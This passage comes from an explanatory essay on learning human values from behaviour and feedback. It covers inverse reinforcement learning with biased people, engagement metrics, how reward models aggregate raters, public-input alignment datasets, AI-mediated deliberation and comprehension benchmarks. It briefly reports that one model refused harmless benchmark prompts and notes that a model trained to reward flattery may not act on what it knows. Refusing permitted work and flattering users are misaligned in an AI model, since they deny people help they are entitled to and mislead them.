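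When the learner wrongly modelled a biased person as merely noisy, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess. In one of these worlds, a short-sighted person heads for a small reward nearby because a larger one is too far off for them to consider. A learner that models all mistakes as random slips infers that the small reward is nearly as good as the large one. By the same reasoning, a family that takes out an expensive loan to get through the week would appear not to mind the interest much.

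Chan and colleagues also found, to their surprise, that irrational people's goals could be easier to infer than rational people's if the learner had the right model of how they behaved. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned far ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they wanted. Drivers who planned only a few steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. The learner had to work out which of four possible reward functions a driver had. Watching the far-sighted drivers left it almost as uncertain as before, while watching the most short-sighted ones helped about as much as ruling out two of the four. In small random worlds, all but one of the kinds of irrationality could improve the learner's estimates, given the right degree of irrationality and enough data.

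In many cases, the learner needed to know only the kind of bias, not its exact strength. This is encouraging, but each simulated person had one bias of a known kind, while real people have a mixture of biases, some of which researchers have probably not discovered.

Even a correct model of how a person makes choices is sometimes not enough to infer their values from their behaviour. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2025) study people whose preferences change as an event approaches. Most work on inverse reinforcement learning assumes exponential discounting, in which a reward loses the same proportion of its value with each period of delay. Psychological evidence fits hyperbolic discounting better, in which a reward after t periods has weight 1/(1 + kt), so its value falls steeply at first and more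 slowly later.

Their example is a gym membership. Buying it costs 1, exercising in the next period costs 16, and the benefit in the period after that is worth 30. With k = 1, the whole plan looks worthwhile on the day of purchase:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1

One period later, with the membership paid for, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1 and going home is worth 0, so the person goes home.

Someone who doesn't foresee that they will change their mind about exercising buys a gym membership and never uses it. Someone who does foresee it never buys one, and someone who sticks to plans buys one and exercises. All three have the same reward function and discount future rewards in the same way, so to infer their values from their behaviour, an observer also has to know how each of them deals with their own changes of mind.

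Skalse and Abate then suppose that the observer knows all of this and has unlimited data. In nearly every environment, there is still a second reward function that produces the same behaviour but makes different actions optimal for a person who discounts exponentially. Exponential discounting is the only kind that never causes preference reversals, so it is a natural way to describe what someone would want if they weighed the future consistently. A person's behaviour may not determine what they would want in this sense, which is close to what they would stand by on reflection. However, the result concerns behaviour in a single environment and does not show that the second reward function is plausible.

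### What users click on and what they want

Online platforms apply revealed preference on an enormous scale, treating engagement, such as clicks, replies and time spent, as a sign that users want what they are getting. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips. The host may refill the bowl while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

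In their model, a user has an impulsive self and a reflective self and looks at one item after another. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, and then the user carries on regardless. An item is worth v on average while the reflective self is interested and nothing afterwards, and each item uses up time that would be worth W elsewhere. A user who visits the platform at all looks at this many items on average:

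1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The average net value to the reflective self is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The platform can measure the number of items but not the value. The table applies the formulas to illustrative numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Items viewed | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
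| Much harder to put down | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Sessions are equally long in the last two rows, but the user gains 10 in one and nothing in the other. If the platform raised p slightly above its value in the third row, the user would stop visiting, after a long period in which every change had seemed to be a success. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users happy, so greed does not explain its mistake. An agency that judged its chatbot by the length of conversations could make the same mistake, since people also talk for a long time to a chatbot that is confusing them.

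The model treats the reflective self's wishes as the person's real ones. This is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, and the number of items viewed could never have established it. Most people would probably accept the assumption in the case of potato chips, but it is less obvious for someone whose reflective self disapproves of every pleasure.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this kind of gap on Twitter (now X). In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which list each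 came from. For each tweet they said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

Overall, people liked the algorithm's choices slightly better than the chronological list (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they liked its political tweets less (by 0.18). The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (by 0.47) and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24), and people felt worse about that side after reading them. Yet Twitter had found in its own randomised experiments that the algorithm makes people spend more time on the platform.

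These differences are modest, and the small overall preference for the algorithm's choices suggests that engagement carries some information about what people want. Engagement seems to be a poor guide mainly for political tweets, which can hold people's attention by making them angry. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general, and they answered questions about single tweets instead of scrolling as they normally would.

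### Supplying what behaviour leaves out

One response to these problems is to observe people in better-chosen situations. In Amin and Singh's grid, an experimenter can move the walls so that the valued square x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four. If the agent goes to y, the experimenter learns that y has some value and roughly how it compares with x. An experimenter who could build any environment would first find the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs of states. For every other state, the agent would then choose between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst. The experimenter can measure the state's value as precisely as they like by adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

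This method removes the ambiguity about x and y, but it assumes that the agent chooses optimally. If an agent reliably chose the worse option, the method would infer the reverse of its values. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further experiments would add nothing. A benefits agency also could not rearrange a family's life to observe how the family responds.

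Another response is to state some assumptions about human error. An agency might assume, for example, that people who miss a deadline and lose food assistance have usually made a mistake. Chan and colleagues' simulations suggest that roughly correct assumptions can be good enough, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that a list of known biases may leave out important ones. Researchers have also tried to learn people's biases from data along with their goals, but Skalse and Abate (2024) report that this met significant practical difficulties. Designing a system to maximise clicks implicitly assumes that people make no errors worth correcting, whereas others can see and dispute an explicit assumption.

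Asking people what they want, instead of inferring it from their behaviour, can still give them tweets that attack their political opponents. Milli and colleagues simulated this approach by taking the twenty or so tweets each person had rated and picking the ten they said they most wanted. The resulting list was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's, almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's list. The pool was small, and Twitter's algorithm had selected about half of it, so a larger pool might have included civil tweets from opponents. Still, some participants apparently did want to read attacks on their opponents, even when answering calmly in a survey.

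What people say is also behaviour, and it can mislead too. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their values differently depending on the order of the questions. In another study, some people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Relying on people's answers means assuming that they mostly know what they want and mostly say so. That assumption is much safer than the one behind counting clicks, particularly for a concrete matter such as whether the woman wants to keep her brother's finances private. However, she can only answer questions that somebody thinks to ask her.

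In 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed treating the problem as a joint task, which they call cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. The person and the machine both aim to satisfy the person's reward function, but only the person knows it. This gives the machine a reason to ask before it acts, and the person a reason to act in ways that teach the machine. For instance, someone showing a friend around a kitchen opens the cupboards, even though this slows down making dinner. Chan and colleagues draw on this work when they note that the behaviour that earns the most reward is generally not the most informative.

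Cooperation improves the data, but the machine still needs a theory of how people teach. If the woman mentions her brother only because she thinks the form requires it, a machine that treats every detail as a deliberate hint will misread her. The approach suits a conversation between one person and an assistant much better than a feed of videos, where users don't know they are teaching anything.

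Language models may offer a further source of assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that people must share some beliefs about what others want and how they go wrong, and a model can pick up such beliefs from people's writing during pretraining. It should then be able to rank the explanations for the discarded letter much as a sensible neighbour would, and put the anti-rational one last. This would not contradict the theorem, because the normative assumptions would still come from people's writing and from the developer's decision to trust the model's judgements.

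This seems the most promising of the replies, because it could supply thousands of small assumptions that no researcher would think to write down. The Twitter audit provides a little supporting evidence. Milli and colleagues had both the readers and the language model GPT-4 judge the tweets' emotions and hostility, and the two sets of judgements led to similar results. But recognising anger in a tweet is much easier than knowing whether a reader is better off for having seen it.

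The assumptions in the text also depend on who wrote it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Families on food assistance probably wrote little of the text. This woman may also differ from people in general. A good guess about what most people in her position want is a reasonable place to start a conversation with her, but it is a poor substitute for asking her. Finally, a model that has this knowledge may not use it, for example if its training rewarded flattery.

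### Whether values are preferences at all

The argument so far has assumed that there is a reward function to find. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt this. They describe a group of views, which they call preferentist, that hold that preferences adequately represent human values and that being rational means satisfying preferences as far as possible. On these views, an AI system is aligned if it satisfies people's preferences.

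One objection is that people construct their preferences, often on the spot, from reasons and from concepts such as loyalty, fairness and dignity. Two women may each decline to tell an agency about a brother's money, one out of loyalty and the other because she distrusts the government. Both rank silence above disclosure, but if the agency promised to keep the brother's name confidential, the loyal sister might agree to report the money and the distrustful one probably wouldn't. A system that had learned only the ranking could not predict this difference or work out what to say to either of them.

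Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue that some values may have no common measure, in which case no single number can represent them. Suppose the woman can't say whether she would rather have $100 more for food or keep her brother's affairs private. If she valued the two equally, raising the offer to $101 should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. She has no exchange rate between food and loyalty to her brother. A reward function must contain one, so if she has to choose on a form, a system that learns from her choice will record an exchange rate she never had.

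A defender of preferences could reply that the reward function only needs to describe outcomes in more detail, so that "declining out of loyalty" and "declining out of distrust" count as different outcomes. This would help with the two sisters, but an observer could then no longer read preferences off visible choices, which was the method's main attraction. It also wouldn't supply the missing exchange rate. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that reward functions can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to make trade-offs. They present their paper as a critical review and research agenda, and don't claim that their argument is decisive.

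The confusion they describe seems to be widespread. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on value alignment published between 2016 and 2024. Most did not define values, and many used preferences as a stand-in. The researchers had expected the papers to engage with human values, and had to add a question to their scoring sheet about whether a paper defined them at all. Their sample probably exaggerates the problem somewhat, because they looked for work that cited four influential papers, three of which are about training models on human preferences or feedback. But those methods also shape the assistants people now use, so papers that build on them are a reasonable place to look.

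Smart and colleagues add that companies already market "value-aligned" products to governments. They report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on such a claim, without an independent evaluation. If "values" in that claim means raters' choices between pairs of answers, a public body can learn little from it about how the system will treat the people who use it.

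Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social role, much as people expect certain things of a good caseworker whatever they privately want. Like a good adviser, the woman's chatbot would then give accurate answers, ask about missing facts, keep confidences and warn her about serious mistakes, none of which requires her complete reward function. It would still have to infer some things about her, because a good adviser also notices when someone is frightened or has misunderstood the question. But it could be useful with far less information about her than a system designed to satisfy her preferences would need.

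Behaviour is also a poor guide to what the standards should be, since the way caseworkers act now includes their shortcuts and bad days. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone with a stake in the system to negotiate the standards. For a benefits chatbot, that would include both the woman and the taxpayers who don't want the chatbot to mention that her brother could pay her landlord directly.

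## Combining the values of many people

Suppose a state agency knew exactly what the woman with the cash gift, her brother and every taxpayer valued. It would still have to decide whether its chatbot should mention that her brother could pay her landlord directly, because no further fact about these people would determine whose wishes should count for more. The agency needs a rule for combining many people's values in one chatbot. Developers who train a model on human feedback already apply such a rule, though probably few of them chose it deliberately.

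### What pooled comparisons favour

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule reward models follow when they combine many people's preferences. They start from hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. The rater's identity is an important case, because developers usually pool many raters' comparisons as if one person had made them all.

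Suppose raters compare three replies to the woman's question. Reply A answers it and adds that rent paid straight to her landlord doesn't count as income. Reply B answers it and links to the full list of what counts. Reply C only answers it. Sixty percent of raters want her to have as much help as possible and rank the replies A, B, C. The other 40 percent see reply A as coaching and rank them B, C, A. The table shows the share of raters who prefer each reply to each of the others.

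| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

Reply A would beat either rival in a straight vote, but the trained system favours B. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard training on comparisons ranks options by their average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda count. They assume unlimited data, pairs of options drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give any score to any option. (Their average also counts each option as half a win against itself, which changes the three figures to about 0.57, 0.63 and 0.30 but leaves the order the same.)

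*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. Training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted average win rate equals its average win rate in the data. In the example, this happens when B scores about 0.3 more than A and 1.5 more than C. These scores predict that B beats A 58 percent of the time and beats C 82 percent of the time. The true figures are 40 and 100 percent, so the two errors cancel out in B's average.

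B could be the right choice, and an agency might well prefer it, because every rater ranks it first or second, while 40 percent rank A last. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda rule favours compromises like this, and that its critics think it rewards blandness.

But the winner also depends on things unrelated to anyone's values. By the general version of the theorem that Halpern and colleagues give, B wins only if reply C makes up more than a fifth of the replies that the developer samples for comparison, and otherwise A wins. Language models tend to produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a few extra versions of C could change the winner from A to B. Developers can give less weight to replies that resemble many others, but then they have to define what counts as similar.

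Data cleaning can change the winner as well. Many developers replace the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before training. Training then ranks replies by how many rivals each defeats, and A wins. Raters can also change the result by misreporting their preferences. If the 60 percent who like A best pretended to like B least, B's average would fall to 0.4 and A would win.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom are well off. Most would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. Suppose that, out of 100 students, 80 each lose 1 point of value from reading a paragraph about the grants that is irrelevant to them, and the other 20 each gain 50. Mentioning the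 grants gains 920 points overall, but the comparisons show only that students preferred leaving them out by 80 to 20. The raters of a benefits chatbot might similarly include few people who have ever needed food assistance.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons from a mixed population are not enough, in general, to determine which option has the highest average value. If each person makes only one comparison, an indifferent population looks the same as one split evenly between two groups with strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person are enough to distinguish such populations under fairly mild conditions, so asking each person for a second comparison would be an easy improvement if those conditions hold.

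These theorems describe an idealised reward model. Real reward models score every reply with the same parameters, which can cause a more basic failure. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model of this kind can score one reply above another that every rater prefers. The proof does not establish how often this happens.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model estimate a range of scores for each reply, so that developers can treat a wide range as a sign of disagreement among raters. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model preferred the harmful reply for 25 percent of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. A model that used the low end of each range preferred it for 13 percent, and was only slightly worse at judging helpfulness. The method can reveal a disagreement, but the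 developer still has to decide what to do about it.

### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It is natural to look for a better rule. In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule can have everything people might want from it. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule has to turn any possible set of individual rankings into one consistent group ranking. Three further requirements seem modest:

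- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the result.

Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all of these requirements. The Borda count fails the second, because the group's ranking of A and B depends on reply C. Majority voting meets all three but doesn't always give a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of people rank the replies A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B. Then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A.

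The theorem assumes that everyone's ranking is already known, so learning people's rankings more accurately does not avoid its result. An agency that combines rankings has to give up one of the requirements, and choosing which one is a value judgment.

*MixDPO* (2026) cites Arrow for the view that no single rule can fully represent pluralistic values, which is a looser claim than the one he proved. His theorem doesn't show that all rules are equally bad or that circular majorities are common. It also doesn't apply to rules that use the strength of people's preferences, provided that strength can be compared between people.

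OpenAI has asked participants to rate criteria for a good response from −10 to 10. But one person's 10 may mean the same as another's 4, and people can exaggerate their ratings to get their way. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* gives both problems as reasons to combine rankings instead.

Another option is to choose a reply at random when preferences are circular. Halpern and colleagues describe a method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat on average. In the circular case, it gives each reply a third of the time. That may be fine when little is at stake, but an agency would struggle to explain to two women with the same question why only one of them heard about the landlord rule.

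### Attempts to ask the public

Researchers have also tried to collect people's values more carefully. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries in late 2023. Participants described their values in a survey, then talked to language models about topics they chose and rated the replies on a sliding scale. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

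The models' ranking depended on who rated them. One model fell seven places among participants in Asia, and another rose seven places among those in Africa. In the US sample, where people saw four or fewer models, even the most popular model was their top choice only 45 percent of the time.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated letting 100 people choose a model for everyone. When all 100 were white Americans, the US sample was more satisfied on average than with a representative 100, but non-white participants were less satisfied. An agency that looked only at average satisfaction would have missed the effect on non-white participants. The models are now old, but people probably still disagree in these ways. The dataset likely understates the disagreement, because the participants were English-speaking online workers.

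People can also choose only from the replies they are shown. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants read everyday requests and chose between replies that the researchers had written or selected to reflect different values. The replies varied in how religious or secular they were, for example, and in whether they emphasised security or self-expression. People's preferences varied widely within every country. The English replies of 21 language models tended to be secular and to emphasise self-expression, a combination that covered only 41 percent of people's preference scores.

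When Zhang and colleagues sampled four replies from a model in the usual way, 60 to 80 percent of the sets contained no traditional or security-minded reply, so raters who wanted one could not show it. Standard training methods therefore failed to teach models these preferences, even from PRISM's replies. To fix this, the researchers asked one model to write four replies "that represent diverse values". Models fine-tuned on the new sets beat the originals about 70 to 90 percent of the time, up from roughly half. Another AI model both chose the preferred replies and judged the results, so the experiment shows that it matters which replies are on offer, but not that real users were happier.

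Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build the Community Alignment dataset, which has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and at least ten people rated each of 2,582 prompts. *PRISM-X* (2026) uses PRISM to test models fine-tuned for individual users, and *PLURAL* (2026) adds another multi-country dataset and uses Community Alignment as a baseline.

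Developers can't tell from ratings of replies why people prefer some to others. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) instead asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and unusable entries. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the share of the other. A statement with 75 percent support in both groups therefore scores higher (0.56) than one with 90 percent in one group and 50 percent in the other (0.45).

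The researchers turned the highest-scoring statements into a constitution, and trained one model on it and another on Anthropic's constitution at the time. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public's version put more weight on impartiality and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias than the other in all nine categories of a standard test, and did about as well in language and mathematics. Its answers to political survey questions were slightly less like those of Americans of every political persuasion, probably because it declined to answer more often.

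This is good evidence that members of the public can write usable principles. But the scoring method finds common ground partly by leaving out principles people disagree on, and it might have excluded a rule about mentioning the landlord. Huang and colleagues also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles, which account for many of the hard cases. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) objects that the process offers no formal guarantees, and proposes treating the choice of principles like the election of a committee. Voting theorists have studied how to make committees represent minorities, so the proposal seems a sensible next step.

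OpenAI instead started from its own rules, the Model Spec. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed it in response to some of the disagreements.

### Helping people to agree

People may also change their minds when they hear from one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) built a system called the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a small group each write an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picks the winners. The members then rank the winning statements themselves and criticise the top one, which the system revises.

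In experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 percent of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had some training and were promised a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about professional mediators. Groups moved about eight percentage points closer to agreement after using the system, but not after only reading and rating one another's opinions. A three-week online assembly of 200 people, chosen to represent the UK population, gave similar results, although views on Brexit didn't change.

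The system's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 percent of the groups on average. The first statements gave their opinions a weight of 29 percent, and the revised statements gave them 36 percent. However, participants' own views moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The system also does not check facts, so a group that misunderstands SNAP could agree on a wrong statement.

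Other AI systems may treat minorities less well. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites evidence that summaries written by language models underrepresent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* adds that the Habermas Machine's predictions have to be equally accurate for everyone, and that language models may predict less well for people who don't write standard English, so the system could misjudge those people's preferences.

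*Habermolt* (2026) goes further and has AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf, because participants otherwise have to keep reading and writing as a discussion develops. A busy parent would find it much easier to take part this way. But the outcome would depend even more on how accurately the representative models that parent, and she may never find out what the representative conceded.

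### What to do when people still disagree

The simplest response is to hold the chatbot to one shared standard, so that everyone gets the same treatment and critics have a single text to dispute. The main objection is that people who disagree with the standard must still live with it, and the PRISM results suggest there could be many of them. This objection is weaker in a public service, because people already live under benefit rules they would not have chosen.

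Personalisation avoids much of the conflict by giving different users different replies. It works well when a choice affects only the user, as with language, length or tone. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can also narrow what people read and reinforce what they already believe, and note calls to limit its extent. An agency's chatbot that mentioned the landlord rule only to users who seemed to approve of such advice would also give some households an advantage over others.

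A system can also represent several views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes three ways to do this. A model might present the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective on request, or vary its answers in proportion to the views of a population. Any of these could suit a question about the ethics of accepting help from relatives. However, somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a woman with a reporting deadline needs to know what to put on the form. Matching the population's views would be worse still, since the system could tell some people at random that cash gifts don't count.

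People who can't agree on an answer might still agree on a fair way to reach one. According to Huang and colleagues, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that value alignment should look for principles that people widely regard as fair rather than for the true moral theory. *Living constitutions* (2026) applies a similar idea to AI models developed for particular countries, and proposes that the public help write and repeatedly revise the models' principles.

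The procedure itself involves value judgements. Huang and colleagues chose the example statements, removed unsuitable ones, set the cut-off and excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. The aim of reaching agreement can also be disputed. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's objection that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should be designed to produce consensus.

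A fair procedure still seems the best answer for questions that affect other people, partly because a benefits agency already has one. Legislators and regulators have decided what counts as income, and a survey of 1,000 people about chatbots shouldn't overrule them. Within those rules, the agency can let each user choose the language and the level of detail. The income regulation doesn't cover some questions, such as whether to mention the landlord rule to users who haven't asked about it. For those, the agency could consult both claimants and taxpayers, publish its decision with reasons, and give the losing side a date when it will reconsider.

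## Tests of language comprehension, from outside and inside the model

Deciding fairly what an agency's chatbot should say about the landlord rule does little good if the chatbot misreads the question. Researchers usually test comprehension by asking a model questions and scoring its answers. Some also examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text.

A high score is good evidence of comprehension only if the model couldn't have got it without understanding the text. The model may have read the question and its answer during training. It may recognise familiar wording and give the usual answer, even when a changed detail makes that answer wrong. Or it may have been lucky, since one try can't distinguish a model that is always right from one that is right four times in five.

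### Easy questions, asked sixteen times

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) guards against all three with questions that are easy for people. The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 families, each made up of an original prompt and three variants. The variants change names, the order of clauses or the look of a picture but require the same skill. Some prompts ask a model to sort a list or obey an odd formatting instruction. Others include a picture. One shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. The researchers keep about four-fifths of the prompts private so that developers can't train on them.

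The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test panel got it wrong at least once. Four people then tried each original prompt without a calculator or other tools, and the researchers dropped its family unless at least three of them succeeded. Because models had already failed these prompts, the scores are a poor guide to how often a model makes mistakes in everyday use. However, 16 of the 18 models in the final results came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so they did not choose the prompts to exploit those models' weaknesses.

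Each model answered every prompt six times. If c of the six answers are right, the single-try score, known as pass@1, is c/6. A stricter score is the probability that four tries drawn at random from the six are all right:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying the scores of a family's four prompts gives the probability that all 16 tries are right.

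Suppose a model gets three of the prompts right every time and the fourth right five times out of six. Of its 24 answers, 23 are correct, or 96 percent. But the fourth prompt scores only 5/15, so the whole family scores 33 percent.

The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8 percent when all 16 tries had to be right. The table compares some of the measured scores with the scores expected from single-try accuracy if errors were entirely random.

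| Model | One try | All 16 tries, if errors were random | All 16 tries, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 49% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 34% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 23% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | under 1% | 18.6% |

Small error rates compound quickly, so a 6.6-point gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 on one try grows to 29.4 points. Opus also refused to answer a few harmless prompts, which lowered its score by 4.4 points. But the measured scores are much higher than they would be if errors were random, because each model's errors are concentrated on certain prompts. Across the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the rest came from prompts that it sometimes got right.

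Consistent errors are easier for an agency to deal with than occasional ones, because a single round of testing should find the consistent ones. An occasional error may pass the test and reach a claimant. Different models also tend to fail on the same prompts. In one family of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. A second model that checks the first one's answers might therefore catch fewer errors than an agency hopes.

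The benchmark doesn't establish that people are more reliable than models. The human testers were right 90.8 percent of the time on the original prompts, below the best models' single-try scores, and nobody asked them to get 16 answers right in a row. Kelly and colleagues attributed all of the human errors to slips.

### Reading words and reading pictures

Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, accounted for 73 percent of wrong answers, so most of the failures had little to do with language. A language model assigned the causes, and a second one agreed with it in 84 percent of cases. On families without pictures, the top nine models got all 16 tries right 83 to 97 percent of the time, compared with 64 to 89 percent on families with pictures. This difference matters more to an agency whose claimants send photographs of letters and payslips than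 to one whose chatbot reads typed questions.

The language results come from only 18 families that test reasoning and language, and only three of those test implied meaning. Three models tied for the best score on the 18, at 88.9 percent, with a margin of error from 72 to 100 percent. One of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, did about as well on vision, at 90.2 percent. These results therefore don't support the conclusion that language is solved and only vision remains.

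In 8 percent of wrong answers, the model solved the familiar version of a question or accepted a false premise. For example, it might give the usual answer to a well-known riddle even though the researchers had changed the riddle's key condition. A benefits chatbot could make the same error. If someone wrote "My brother paid my landlord", it might answer the more common question about a brother giving cash, and wrongly say that the money counts as income.

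Reliability also depends on how much a model reasons before it answers, which developers can adjust. With the setting turned down from high to low, Gemini 4 Carbon's score for all 16 tries fell from 84 to 63 percent on reasoning and language, and from 98 to 55 percent on mathematical and symbolic tasks. Its vision score barely changed. GPT-6.2 Astra's score on reasoning and language didn't fall at the low setting. Because the effect varies by model and task, an agency that wants faster or cheaper replies has to test the exact model and setting it plans to use.

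### Languages that nobody speaks

The questions in *Humanity's First Exam* are new, but most are in ordinary English, where knowing which words usually go together helps. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) designed tasks where this knowledge hinders. Emily Bender and her co-authors introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in 2021, and people often use it to mean that a language model strings words together by probability, without regard to meaning. The study tests a strong version of this view, that surface patterns (such as which words or symbols tend to occur together) are enough to explain what models write.

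The researchers described invented languages to the models in plain English, gave no examples, and asked for text in those languages. Correct answers contained letter combinations that are very rare in English.

A model might produce strange text just because its prompt was strange. To test this, the researchers compared three requests. The first asked for an ordinary story. The second listed some rare letter pairs but still asked for a story in ordinary English. The third described the same pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language. In GPT-4o's typical output, the rare pairs made up none of the text for the first request, 0.2 percent for the second and 57 percent for the third. Listing the pairs in the prompt therefore had little effect by itself.

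In another task, the models had to add an irrelevant verb next to each main verb. When also told that the two verbs should be unrelated in meaning, every model chose less similar verbs, even though verbs that appear close together in English are usually related.

The hardest tasks were translations between two invented languages. In one language, the ending -qw marks the past tense, -jx the present and -kz the future. In the other, -jx marks the past, -kz the present and -qw the future, so a model that copies the endings gets every tense wrong. A correct translation had to follow about 15 rules at once. In a harder version, the correct translation also shared no characters with the prompt. Qwen3, with its reasoning switched on, occasionally produced a perfect translation. Its typical answer on the harder version scored 0.65 out of 1 for similarity to the correct translation. GPT-4o scored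 0.06, and two other open models scored zero.

The answers were almost certainly not in the models' training data. The researchers searched eight large collections of training text for 19 strings that would suggest the answers were there, and found only one, in unrelated contexts.

This is good evidence against the strong parrot view, because it is hard to see how surface patterns could produce a perfect translation under such rules. A few successes are enough to refute that view, but not to show that the models are reliable. The models were fairly old, and they did worse as the symbols became less familiar. Zimmerman and colleagues call the results initial and don't claim that the models understand as people do.

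The weakest results came from a version of Llama that had received only pretraining. Its output did not reliably differ between when it was told to use the rare letter pairs and when it merely read them. Lupyan similarly found in informal tests that models with only pretraining struggled to write truly meaningless or ungrammatical sentences on request. Models seemed to acquire this ability after a little further training on instructions, even though that training contained no examples of judging grammar. When a model seems not to understand an instruction, it may therefore often be failing to treat the text as an instruction.

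### What people mean but don't say

People often speak indirectly to an agency, and its staff have to infer what they mean. If a caseworker asks a woman who gave her the money and she replies that her family has had enough trouble already, she is probably declining to answer.

Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models on implied meaning with 943 multiple-choice questions in English and the same number in Mandarin Chinese. Some questions describe a short invented scene, while others use longer dialogues from television comedies. The models had to recognise, for example, that "The kitchen is a bit warm" can be a request to open a window. Every model did worse on the longer dialogues than on comparable invented scenes.

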